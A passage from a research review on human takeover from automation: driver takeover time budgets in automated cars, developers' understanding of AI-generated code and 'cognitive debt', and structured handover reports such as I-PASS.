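where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About one driver in 47 would miss the deadline. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the figure at 0.5%, so ignoring the skew would hide three-quarters of the failures.

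A driver who first touches the brake after 6.9 seconds has met the 7-second deadline but will still hit the obstacle. If drivers need even one second to steer around it, they have to act within 6 seconds, and the share who are too late rises to 5.1%.

The choice of experiment affects the estimate as much as the formula does. Liang and colleagues also list a 2018 study by Li and colleagues in which older drivers were reading when the request came. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds, and by the same calculation 8.3% of them would take more than 7 seconds. But their situation was not urgent, so some may have been slow because they had no need to hurry. The figure for readers in an emergency could be lower.

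These percentages depend on the assumed shape of the distribution and become less reliable at longer times. For a budget of 10 seconds, the first group's share falls to about 0.16%, or one in 600, which is too small to check in an experiment with a few dozen drivers. The figure also leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep, who may account for many of the real failures. Zhang and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their data cannot be used to predict crashes or establish a safe time budget. They found that conditions with longer average times also had wider spreads (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the average driver probably delays the slowest ones even more.

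### When drivers understand what is around them

Seven seconds is a common time budget in experiments with distracted drivers. Gold and colleagues tested it in 2013, and their participants took over after 2.89 seconds on average. The drivers steered or braked in good time, but according to Liang and colleagues, the study also found that they had low situation awareness with this budget.

Liang (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined how awareness relates to each part of the response. In a fixed-base simulator, 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 did a memory task while the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h. They pressed a button when the position of a blue box matched an earlier one. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car detected two crashed vehicles in its lane. Three beeps and a written message gave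 the driver 7 seconds' warning to take over. The driver had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and return.

Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task. After each takeover, they answered questions about their awareness. They also rated how demanding the task had been and how capable they had felt. Liang calls the difference between capability and demand *spare capacity*. Liang also inferred it from eye movements, such as how long drivers looked at the side mirrors.

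Liang then trained statistical models to predict each driver's response. The simplest model used only personal characteristics, such as age, experience and trust in automation. The table shows how much its typical error fell when Liang added awareness or spare capacity.

| Predicted response | Awareness added | Spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the eyes return to the road | 9.7% | 1.2% |
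| Time until the driver presses the button for manual control | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| Time until the first steering or pedal input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% | 13.1% |

Awareness mainly helped predict drivers' quick early reactions. Spare capacity better predicted when they made their first real input and how smoothly they drove afterwards. Liang concludes that awareness speeds up reflexive responses and that spare capacity largely determines the quality of the takeover.

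The second part of that conclusion is less certain than the percentages suggest. Drivers rated themselves after the takeover, so having just braked hard could have led them to report that the task was demanding. Traffic could also explain some of the link, because drivers braked harder in dense traffic, and dense traffic would also make them look at their mirrors for longer and feel less capable. The compared models include personal characteristics, awareness and spare capacity, but do not list traffic density as a separate input.

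Other studies have had similar results. Liang cites a 2024 study by Jia, Huang and Du in which higher awareness did not always mean an earlier or better takeover. In a 2021 study by Agrawal and Peeta, awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on its quality, but mental stress made the takeover worse.

Liang's experiment does not show that drivers can manage without understanding the road, because the problem was always a crash in the driver's own lane and the solution was always to move left. After a ten-minute practice drive and a few takeovers, participants could know what had happened and what to do before they looked up. They still had to find a gap in the traffic, but they rarely had to work out what kind of problem they faced. A real takeover request might come from missing lane markings, a sensor fault or an object on the road, and the right response is different for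 each.

Alerts could provide some of the missing information. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating where the hazard is do not shorten takeover time, but point out that they could still improve awareness. For example, a driver who hears a warning from the left might not respond any sooner, but might avoid steering into a car on that side.

### Driving smoothly again

After the first input, a driver still has to bring the car safely past the hazard and settle into normal driving. Fast responses can make this harder. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked hard or steered sharply.

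Researchers judge this phase by measures such as the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the minimum time to collision (how close in time the car came to hitting something). Each can mislead when used alone. For example, Liang and colleagues note that a driver can achieve a long, seemingly safe minimum time to collision by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and, on a busy road, could surprise the driver behind.

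None of the drivers in Liang's experiment had an accident when given 7 seconds to take control. But in dense traffic they steered and braked more sharply than on an empty road, felt more at risk and were less satisfied with how they had done. A harder memory task also made them feel more at risk, but it did not significantly change how sharply they steered or braked.

Liang measured how long drivers took from their first input until they either no longer needed to brake or had changed lane. Neither the traffic nor the memory task significantly changed this period. Drivers who finished in less than a second performed poorly, probably because they rushed or overreacted. Those who took a long time also performed worse, braking harder and steering more sharply. Liang concludes that drivers need at least one second after taking control to act safely. Other research found a similar figure, 0.9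 seconds, but this is a minimum for avoiding a collision, not the time a driver needs to settle down.

Fatigue can make the recovery worse. Liang cites a 2019 study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers had 5 seconds to respond. Tired drivers braked harder than alert ones, chose an unsuitable path more often and had a higher risk of crashing.

### How long the time budget should be

The evidence on smooth driving suggests that a time budget should be longer than the driver's takeover time. Liang and colleagues call the difference the *takeover buffer*. In the studies they reviewed, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the budgets that researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds beyond it. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

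The average buffer partly reflects which time budgets researchers chose to test. In 8 of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget was as long as the longest one the researchers had tried, or longer. A researcher who compares only 4 seconds with 7 can find that 7 is better, but can't tell whether 12 would be better still.

Some studies tried much longer time budgets. In 2018, Wan and Wu tested six budgets between 3 and 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. In 2020, Yin and Pan found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. These findings don't contradict each other, because one is about efficiency and the other is about how people felt.

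Giving drivers too much time may also cause problems. Huang and Pitts argued in 2022 that drivers can mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, because they look up and see nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues propose that takeover quality follows an inverted U, rising as drivers get more time and then slowly falling. They present this as a qualitative idea, without fitting a curve to data. The rise is well supported, but the case for the fall rests more on efficiency and comfort than on evidence of extra crashes.

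In Liang's experiment, drivers performed best and felt safest when 5 to 6 seconds remained after they had taken over. Every driver had the same time budget of 7 seconds, so these were the drivers who had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have done well because they were more skilled or had an easier situation. The result therefore doesn't show that a slow responder would do equally well with a longer budget. To find that out, a researcher would have to vary the budget.

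Drivers did say that they wanted more time. Their preferred budget grew with how long they had taken, and Liang summarises the relationship as

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

A driver who took over after 2 seconds would want about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who needed 5 seconds would want about 10.4. These figures are opinions from people who had experienced only 7 seconds, but they are a reason to think that the shortest time budget drivers would accept is longer than the shortest one most could survive.

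Liang proposes a time budget that adapts to the driver. The car would predict the takeover time and add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is under 3 seconds, or 5.30 seconds if it is over. The average error against drivers' stated preferences was 13% lower than with a fixed 7 seconds. However, Liang took the two buffer lengths from the same drivers' preferences, so some improvement was likely. The rule also gives drivers just over the 3-second threshold less time than slightly faster drivers. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get 8.4.

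Predicting takeover time is harder. Liang's best model still had a typical error of 1.1 seconds, and it used ratings that drivers gave afterwards. A car would have to make its prediction from cameras and other sensors before requesting a takeover. No participant has yet driven with Liang's adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is unknown.

The car's sensors also limit how much warning it can give. To give 7 seconds' warning at 120 km/h, a car must detect the problem from at least 233 metres away. Liang reports that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers on the road 10 seconds, which requires 333 metres. A car can give that much warning of the end of a motorway or of roadworks on a map, but not of a vehicle that suddenly brakes ahead. Liang excludes such emergencies from the adaptive scheme and expects the car to handle them itself.

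### From the simulator to the road

Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, 5 used a real car, 40 used a simulator with a moving platform, and the rest used simpler simulators. Takeover times averaged 2.67 seconds in the simplest simulators and 2.57 seconds in the group that combined moving platforms and real cars, and realism had no significant effect in the mixed-effects model. These results suggest that the choice of simulator matters little, but they provide little evidence about real roads because so few of the studies used a real car.

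The largest set of road data in the Delft review comes from a 2019 paper by Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi on tests of automated cars in California. It covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72-second average in Zhang and colleagues' collection, and take this as evidence that times on the road can differ substantially from those in simulators.

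The difference may have more to do with the people than with the road. Someone testing an automated car for its manufacturer is probably watching the traffic and expecting to intervene. The simulator studies suggest that this matters. In Zhang and colleagues' model, drivers who had to monitor the road took 1.62 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds for drivers free to do something else in the same situation. In other experiments, being able to anticipate the request shortened the response by about half a second, and experience shortened it by about a second. A driver reading a phone on a quiet motorway has none of these advantages, so the Californian average would be a poor basis for that driver's time budget.

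Simulator studies can make takeover times look longer or shorter than they would be on the road. Participants know that they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower than they would be in danger. But they also know that the experiment is about takeovers, which may make them faster. Liang's participants received a request within a minute of the automation starting, nine times in a row. A driver who has travelled for two hours without a request may be half asleep or absorbed in a film, and may not immediately recognise the sound. The sizes of these two biases probably vary with the situation, so no fixed correction can account for both.

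Zhang and colleagues argue that simulators are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size in seconds. Holding a phone probably delays a takeover on a real road too, since the driver still has to put it down, but the delay may not be 1.33 seconds. A manufacturer can use simulator studies to choose between two alerts or to decide whether to allow handheld devices, but it needs road data from ordinary drivers to decide how many seconds to give drivers to take over.

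## What people understand of work a machine did for them

When a developer takes over half-finished code, how much they already know about it depends largely on who wrote it. Taking over is easiest when they wrote the code themselves.

### Resuming one's own work

In Altmann and Trafton's experiments, the resumption lag was only a few seconds. They explain it with a model called *memory for goals*. A goal is a small intention, such as "make the invoice page accept the new dates". Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal is the easiest to retrieve. Activation rises whenever a person uses the goal and decays in between. During an interruption, the goals of the interrupting task become more active and the original goal becomes harder to retrieve. A cue can reactivate it, but only if the person linked the cue to the goal beforehand. A half-typed line of code may remind its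 writer what they were about to do but mean nothing to anyone else.

In the version of the model that they published in 2002, a goal's activation is

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

where *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time in seconds since they first formed it.

Suppose a developer thinks about a goal 20 times in ten minutes of programming. The goal's activation is ln(20/√600), or −0.20, and an hour's interruption lowers it to −1.18. A second developer watches an agent do the same work and thinks about the goal only twice in those ten minutes, so its activation is −2.51 even before an interruption. For the first developer, activation would fall that low only after an interruption of more than 16 hours. Altmann and Trafton developed the model for much shorter interruptions in the laboratory, so the 16 hours is only an illustration. But the comparison suggests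 that taking part in the work could matter more than returning to it promptly. If a developer never thought about the goal, *n* is zero and there is no memory of it for a cue to revive.

Programmers take much longer to resume than Altmann and Trafton's students did. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers and surveyed 414 programmers. People started editing within a minute in only about a tenth of the sessions, and in most they first visited other parts of the code. Some programmers leave themselves cues, such as a note or a deliberate compile error where they left off. Programmers may also spend part of the delay planning the next change rather than remembering what they were doing.

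Handing work to an agent is also a kind of interruption. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and 11 said they switched to another work task while they waited. Pu and colleagues point out that the agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so the person has to monitor both the agent and the other task. A developer who returns to the agent's work may also remember a plan the agent has since abandoned, such as how to format dates.

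### Self-written, generated and unseen code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig measured how much a person's part in the work affects what they understand of it. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. Each required one method, a named block of code that does one job. One removed the final line break from a text, another converted percentages to grades, and the third calculated invoices.

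Each participant wrote one method alone, wrote another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The method assigned to each condition varied between participants. Participants read each description before they found out whether they could use the model, and they did not know that a test of understanding would follow. Their code had to pass the researchers' tests before they moved on.

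An experimenter then planted four faults in each participant's two methods, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. Participants searched for these faults, and for five more in an otherwise correct solution to the third task that they had not seen before. They could not use any other tools.

| | Self-written | Written with the chat model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
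| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, raw average | 37.1 s | 60.4 s | 108.5 s |
| Time per fault found, regression estimate | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked places that had no fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The regression adjusts for differences in skill, task and order. It uses the logarithm of the time, so a few very slow searches affect it less than they affect the raw average.

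Participants knew generated code much better than code they had not seen, so they evidently learned something by writing prompts and fitting the answers into a program. The difference between generated and self-written code was smaller and less certain. Participants needed an estimated 22% less time per fault in code they had written alone than in generated code, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 38%.

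Much of that difference came from memory. Participants said they noticed 59.3% of the faults they found in self-written code because they remembered the original code, compared with 34.3% in generated code. Multiplying these figures by the share of faults found suggests that they recognised about 52% of all the planted faults from memory in their own code and 27% in generated code. They found another 36% in their own code and 53% in generated code in other ways, mainly by reasoning. On this rough calculation, recall accounts for the entire advantage of self-written code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have partly measured recall, but argue that both recall and understanding matter to a developer. Since participants searched soon after programming, the advantage might be smaller a month later, when they would have forgotten much of their own code too.

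Some of the advantage may also come from spending more time on the problem rather than from writing the code oneself. Participants worked about ten minutes longer on the method they wrote alone. Five of them believed the mistakes they made while programming had taught them where to look for faults. People don't get this benefit when a model writes correct code the first time.

### How long the time saved lasts

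Participants took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average to write a method alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the model, so the model saved them 610 seconds. They then lost some of this time when they searched the generated code for faults. On the raw averages, each fault took 23.3 seconds longer to find than in self-written code, which would cancel the saving after

610 / (60.4 − 37.1) ≈ 26 faults.

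The regression estimates put the penalty at 9.1 seconds per fault, and the saving would last for

610 / (41.6 − 32.5) ≈ 67 faults.

The second figure better describes a typical search, but the first may be more relevant to a manager, because a team's total working hours include the unusually slow searches. Neither figure is precise. The confidence interval for the regression estimate alone runs from about 38 faults to more than a thousand.

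These calculations also leave out the faults that participants missed. They missed an average of 0.8 of the four faults in a generated method and 0.46 in a self-written one, or roughly one extra fault for every three generated methods. After the extra half-minute of searching, the model's net saving was 580 seconds per method. That saving disappears if each extra missed fault later takes more than about 28 minutes to find and repair. A fault that reaches customers could easily take longer.

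The break-even figures do not apply to large systems, because the saving and the penalty would both change. Participants could read a whole method in a couple of minutes. In a program with thousands of files, a developer must first find the relevant code and work out what else depends on it. Someone who has not learned the structure may lose a lot of time on the first fault and less on later ones, so assuming a fixed penalty per fault makes little sense. Participants who saw little difference in these small tasks expected the difference to grow in larger programs.

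The time saved could grow as well. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, gave 20 students harder problems, including bugs in large open-source projects. With an agent that could edit files and run code, the students got 35% more of the work right than with a less autonomous assistant, and spent about half as much of their own time. They also said the agent's output was hard to understand. Nobody has yet measured both the time saved and the later harm from lost understanding on work of that size.

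### Cognitive debt

Developers have started to call this delayed effect *cognitive debt*. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) defines it as the gap that builds up between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to work on it. The debt therefore depends on what work they still have to do. Developers do not need to understand code they never have to change, but they may need to if an automated system unexpectedly hands the work back to them.

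The debt metaphor comes from *technical debt*, the future cost of releasing immature code to save time, which Cunningham described in 1992. Tavantzis and colleagues summarise a later model by Storey that distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code, cognitive debt is the loss of shared understanding among the people who work on it, and intent debt is the loss of recorded goals and reasons. The distinction is useful because each kind needs a different repair. A developer cannot learn from tidier code why an agent removed a check, and a written reason helps only someone who can follow the code it refers to.

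A team is not necessarily harmed when one member does not understand some code, if a colleague can explain it. Teams can rely on this less when an agent wrote the code, because possibly no one on the team ever understood it.

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, discussions and other practitioner sources, and found that cognitive debt can build up unnoticed while code works and passes its tests. The Java experiment supports this, since participants did not know the self-written and generated methods equally well even though both had passed the same tests. The review cannot show how common the problem is, because its search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding" and so mostly found people who had already noticed it.

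Surveys suggest that many people notice they understand code less well when AI helped write it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), about 64% of students agreed that they understood self-written code better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they more often lost track of what their code should do when they worked with AI. They also reported reading documentation and stepping through code with a debugger less often, but finding and fixing bugs about as often as without AI. They seem to need to understand their code just as much, but to do less of what builds that understanding.

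### Why other experiments give different answers

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people understand less of work that AI helped them do. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that AI assistance clearly reduced what developers learned. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used a coding agent did worse on some questions about their own code but not on others. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference. The three experiments made different comparisons and tested different things.

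| Experiment | Comparison | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | AI assistant or none, in separate groups | A new programming library | 50% with AI, 67% without |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent or restricted chatbot, in separate groups | The participant's own program | Agent group lower on three of four question types |
| Qiao and colleagues | GitHub Copilot or none, for the same people | An existing program | 48% with Copilot, 52% without |

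Shen and Tamkin tested whether people had learned a skill. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. They then took a quiz. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, so the widely reported "17% lower" means 17 percentage points. The engineers with AI were not significantly faster. According to The Decoder, those without it ran into more errors, which apparently helped them grasp the concepts. This matches what five participants in the Java experiment said about their own mistakes. But the quiz tested knowledge of a library, and an expert in Trio would do well on it without knowing anything about a program an agent had just written.

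The experiment by Balepur and colleagues is closer to a handback. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 25-square board. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of AI help, and students with no AI at all could have had different results.

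The students then answered questions without access to their full program. In one type of question, they saw two pieces of code that did the same thing and had to pick the one from their program. Agent users chose correctly 59% of the time, hardly better than guessing, compared with 96% for chatbot users. This mostly tests memory for wording, which a developer can manage without. The gap matters more for questions about the purpose of a piece of their own code, where agent users scored 63% and chatbot users 86%.

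The two groups did about equally well at predicting how a change to the code would affect the game (74% and 75% correct). Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, though both groups got about a quarter of them wrong. The researchers also suggest that agent users understood how the game behaved without knowing how the code worked, which seems plausible because people can learn a game's behaviour by playing it.

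Next, all the students had to add features using only the chatbot. The former agent users did no better or worse overall, but a statistical model suggests that two effects cancelled out. They started with more complete code, which was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in the accuracy of the extended game, but their poorer comprehension was associated with a loss of about 20. Balepur and colleagues did not assign comprehension at random, so these figures are not firm estimates of causal effects. Still, they show how a successor can benefit from an agent's partial work and be held back by not understanding it.

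Qiao and colleagues found no effect of Copilot on understanding, but their study does not rule one out. Their 15 graduate students added features to a web application of 3,818 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they passed 7.2 of 13 tests on average, compared with 4.2 without, but understood the application no better. By then they had already spent half an hour in the same code, which should have raised their comprehension scores. Copilot may have reduced their understanding and familiarity may have made up for it, although tiredness late in a session of nearly two hours could also have lowered their scores. With only 15 people, a moderate difference in either direction would be hard to detect.

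The questions also covered mostly code that neither the students nor Copilot had written, so in both conditions the students had to understand someone else's program. Even when they worked alone, they answered only about half the questions correctly. A person's own part in the work probably matters more for understanding the code they helped produce than for understanding the code around it.

Other trials show that AI help does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who used it to generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

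People have some idea of how well they understand generated code. In the Java experiment, participants who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per fault. In the web game experiment, students' ratings also correlated with their scores. These judgements are rough, though, because 18 of the 33 participants who rated both of their Java methods gave them the same score. Someone who can judge how well they understand a piece of code may still misjudge whether it is correct, which could explain why Dissanayake and colleagues found that people were confident in solutions with hidden defects.

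### What active checking changes

People who had the same tools differed widely in how well they understood the generated code, and those who did more with the code usually understood it better. Qiao and colleagues divided their 15 students into higher and lower scorers on the test they took after using Copilot. The higher scorers went back an average of 10.8 times to look at the code just after writing or inserting some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the lower scorers.

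Students who scored lower on the questions spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for those who scored higher. A student can follow a clear explanation without comparing it with the rest of the program. Returning to the code after a change gives the student a chance to notice that a function does not do what they expected. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

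Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who used an agent. Those who accepted its changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who let them through automatically averaged 62%. Students who described the code they wanted in technical terms also did better than those who pasted in the task description. In the Java experiment, participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the model's code took longer to find each fault. The gap was widest among Shen and Tamkin's participants, where those who asked conceptual questions scored 65% or more and those who delegated the coding scored below 40%.

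None of these comparisons shows that checking caused the better understanding, because participants chose how to work. Skilled programmers find it easier to check code and also score better on tests. The seven students who accepted changes file by file had done better on a test of web programming before they started. The pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but they had only 27 agent users and describe the analysis as exploratory. Review may also have limits, since even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the average of the chatbot users, who had written more of their own code.

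To establish the cause, researchers would have to assign people to different ways of working. Pu and colleagues came close when they tested Sidecar, a side chat that can read an agent's work in progress and point out decisions the agent has made. Sixteen people worked both with and without it. With Sidecar, they switched away less, felt more involved and noticed choices they had not specified in their instructions. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to relate the suggestions to what the agent was doing. The comparison used surveys and recorded behaviour, so it does not show whether Sidecar would have better prepared them to take over.

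How well people understand the work may also depend on what they expect to do afterwards. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), each with 172 participants, that tested the effects of relying on an external aid instead of memory. The aid improved immediate performance but worsened results on a surprise memory test. The harm almost vanished when participants knew the test was coming, even though they still had to use the aid. The participants in the Java experiment did not expect a test of understanding, and only 16% of the students who built the game expected to extend it. Developers who expect an agent to finish the work have little reason to try to learn from its output, so they could learn more if they knew they might have to finish it themselves.

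## What a handover report must carry

A developer who left an agent to work alone may know little about the code it produced. A handover report that covers what they don't know can save them much of the work of finding out. Bishop and colleagues cite case studies of shift work in manufacturing and customer service, where workplaces without a standard handover sheet lost time repeating work. One chief executive complained that employees "keep solving the problems over and over again during shifts".

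A successor needs to know the current state of the task, what that state means for the goal, what the predecessor tried, what remains uncertain and what should happen next. The first, second and last of these correspond roughly to the three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. A record of failed attempts saves the successor from repeating them, and a list of uncertain findings helps the successor see what to check before relying on them.

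*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for agents that work in the background while their users do something else. It holds the goal, the constraints, the observable state, the available actions and the history. Users should be able to understand the situation without reading the whole history, and the interface should show uncertainty when the agent cannot establish the current state. The record has no separate place for reasons, such as why the agent removed the date check. The paper illustrates the proposal with small tasks, such as playing music and running a countdown, and reports no test with users.

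### Why a complete list of facts can fail

Common ground is what two people both know and can each assume the other knows. In Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 theory, people in conversation constantly judge what they can take for granted and what they need to spell out. If one of them guesses wrong, the other can ask. The writer of a report has to make all these guesses in advance, often without knowing who will read it.

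How much a list of facts conveys depends on the reader. Bishop and colleagues describe a 2019 review by Jediah Clark and others, which found 19 handover techniques in high-risk industries. Air traffic controllers use a checklist called PRAWNS, which covers plain facts such as the runway in use and the barometric pressure. It can be brief because controllers share the training they need to interpret those facts. SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a common format in healthcare, instead requires an interpretation of the patient's condition.

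Suppose the coding agent reports that it edited three files, upgraded a library and removed a check, and that the invoice test fails. The list is accurate and complete. A developer who knows the program well might realise that the obvious repair to the invoice module would make existing bookings unreadable, but one who joined last month probably would not. Adding another 40 accurate facts about the edited files would only make the danger harder to find.

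### Hospital shift changes and I-PASS

Hospitals have tested structured handovers more thoroughly than anyone else. The best-known programme is I-PASS, which researchers developed for residents (doctors in specialist training) handing over patients at the end of a shift. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates what they heard so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

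In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied I-PASS in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. Nurses searched medical records and collected incident reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after I-PASS was introduced.

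| Outcome per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm from medical care | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Non-preventable harm from medical care | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

The study covered 10,740 admissions, and the difference was about one fewer error per 18 admissions. Spoken handovers took 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 minutes after it, so the improvement did not require noticeably longer conversations.

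The main weakness is that the researchers compared each hospital with its own past. Other changes during those 18 months, such as a separate safety campaign, could have reduced errors too. This is less likely to explain the whole result because the hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event would not have affected them all at the same stage. Non-preventable harm also hardly changed, which suggests the nurses had not simply become less thorough. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, and medication error rates did not change. The two doctors also initially agreed on only about 70% of their classifications.

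It is also hard to know which part of the programme helped. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a publicity campaign. A software company that gave its agent's reports the five I-PASS headings would copy only a small part of the programme.

A later study by Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals, with 18 months of outside coaching. The share of spoken handovers containing all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share in which the receiver gave a good synthesis rose from 31% to 83%. According to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), major harmful events that residents linked to handovers fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per person per year.

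The 47% figure is larger than the 23% in the 2014 study, but it is weaker evidence. It covers only handover-related events and comes from surveys of residents who knew about the programme, with a response rate of 58.6%. Like the 2014 figure, it rests on a before-and-after comparison. The study does help address one doubt about the earlier research, which took place at hospitals where the programme's developers worked. *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication* quotes Landrigan, a co-author, on this point, but he also co-founded the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, so the follow-up was not fully independent either.

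Smaller studies suggest that better reports are easier to achieve than better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, assessed 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine quality measures had improved 18 months after the I-PASS intervention, but readmissions, urinary infections and blood clots had not changed significantly. These outcomes depend on many things besides the handover, so a real benefit could be too small to detect. An audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, found improvement in every handover element despite poor information systems and shortages of supplies.

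Most of the evidence concerns trainees. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* raises the question of whether more experienced doctors would keep using the format. Experienced developers might likewise skip headings that cover what they already know.

The receiver's synthesis is the part of I-PASS most often missing from software, and the only one of the five elements that shows whether the receiver has understood the message. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that people can find an explanation clear without understanding the subject, so designers need separate evidence of understanding. For a handback, a developer could write a sentence predicting what the next change will do and compare it with the report before editing anything.

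### Notes that language models draft

A busy doctor may leave things out of a handover note, and a language model can draft one from the patient's record in seconds. Bishop and colleagues summarise three evaluations of such notes. In 2024, Hartman and colleagues compared model-written notes for emergency patients with physicians' notes and found that the model's notes could be useful but needed careful safety evaluation before hospitals relied on them. In 2025, Genes and colleagues asked emergency staff to review generated summaries, and the staff found omissions and mischaracterisations. In 2026, R. J. Chen and colleagues reported that nurses at several hospitals in Taiwan saved documentation time by using a model with tightly restricted prompts, though they had to verify every note.

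The Taiwanese safeguard would be harder to apply to a handback. The outgoing nurse has spent the shift with the patient, so can notice if the draft leaves out a fall. When a coding agent drafts a report of its own work, the first person to read it is usually the developer taking over, who was not following the work and so is less able to spot what is missing.

These evaluations mostly assess the quality of the draft or the time it saves. They do not show whether a doctor who relies on a generated note understands the patient as well as one who reads a colleague's note. The models also generally worked from a single source, such as the electronic record, so they could not include anything staff had noticed but not recorded there.

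### Combining a log with a worker's report

Bishop and colleagues developed a method that uses both the system's log and the worker's own account. People's memories are least reliable where a report would be most useful. In a 2013 study by Yang and colleagues, junior doctors relied on memory more often for information that took longer to verify, and made more errors as a result. A log can correct some of those errors.

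To test the method, Bishop and colleagues had 13 students play a game set in a simplified hospital. Each student had ten minutes to fetch medicines and carry messages for five patients, with a two-minute memory game halfway through. They could not finish in time. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who knew nothing about the game. The log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, so only the student knew what a patient had asked for.

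The method has six steps:

1. Fixed rules turn each log entry into a simple fact, such as "Lily received medicine 1". A language model rewrites the student's report as short standard sentences, which further rules turn into facts of the same kind.
2. The program matches people and objects across the two sources. A language model helps with vague descriptions such as "someone to the north".
3. The program marks each fact from the student's report as confirmed by the log, new or in conflict with it. It keeps both versions of a conflict.
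4. Later events replace earlier ones. If Lily needed medicine 1 and then received it, the need disappears.
5. The program arranges the remaining facts by room and by patient.
6. A language model writes the report from this arrangement. One version includes everything, and a selective version covers only unfinished needs and the places that matter for them.

The fourth step matters most for a coding agent's log, which might contain a dozen failed test runs. Only the last run describes the current state. The successor may want the earlier runs as history, but a report that listed them as current problems would be misleading.

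Bishop and colleagues scored the reports by the searching each could save a successor. If a report narrows a patient's location to some of the rooms where a successor would otherwise look, it earns the share

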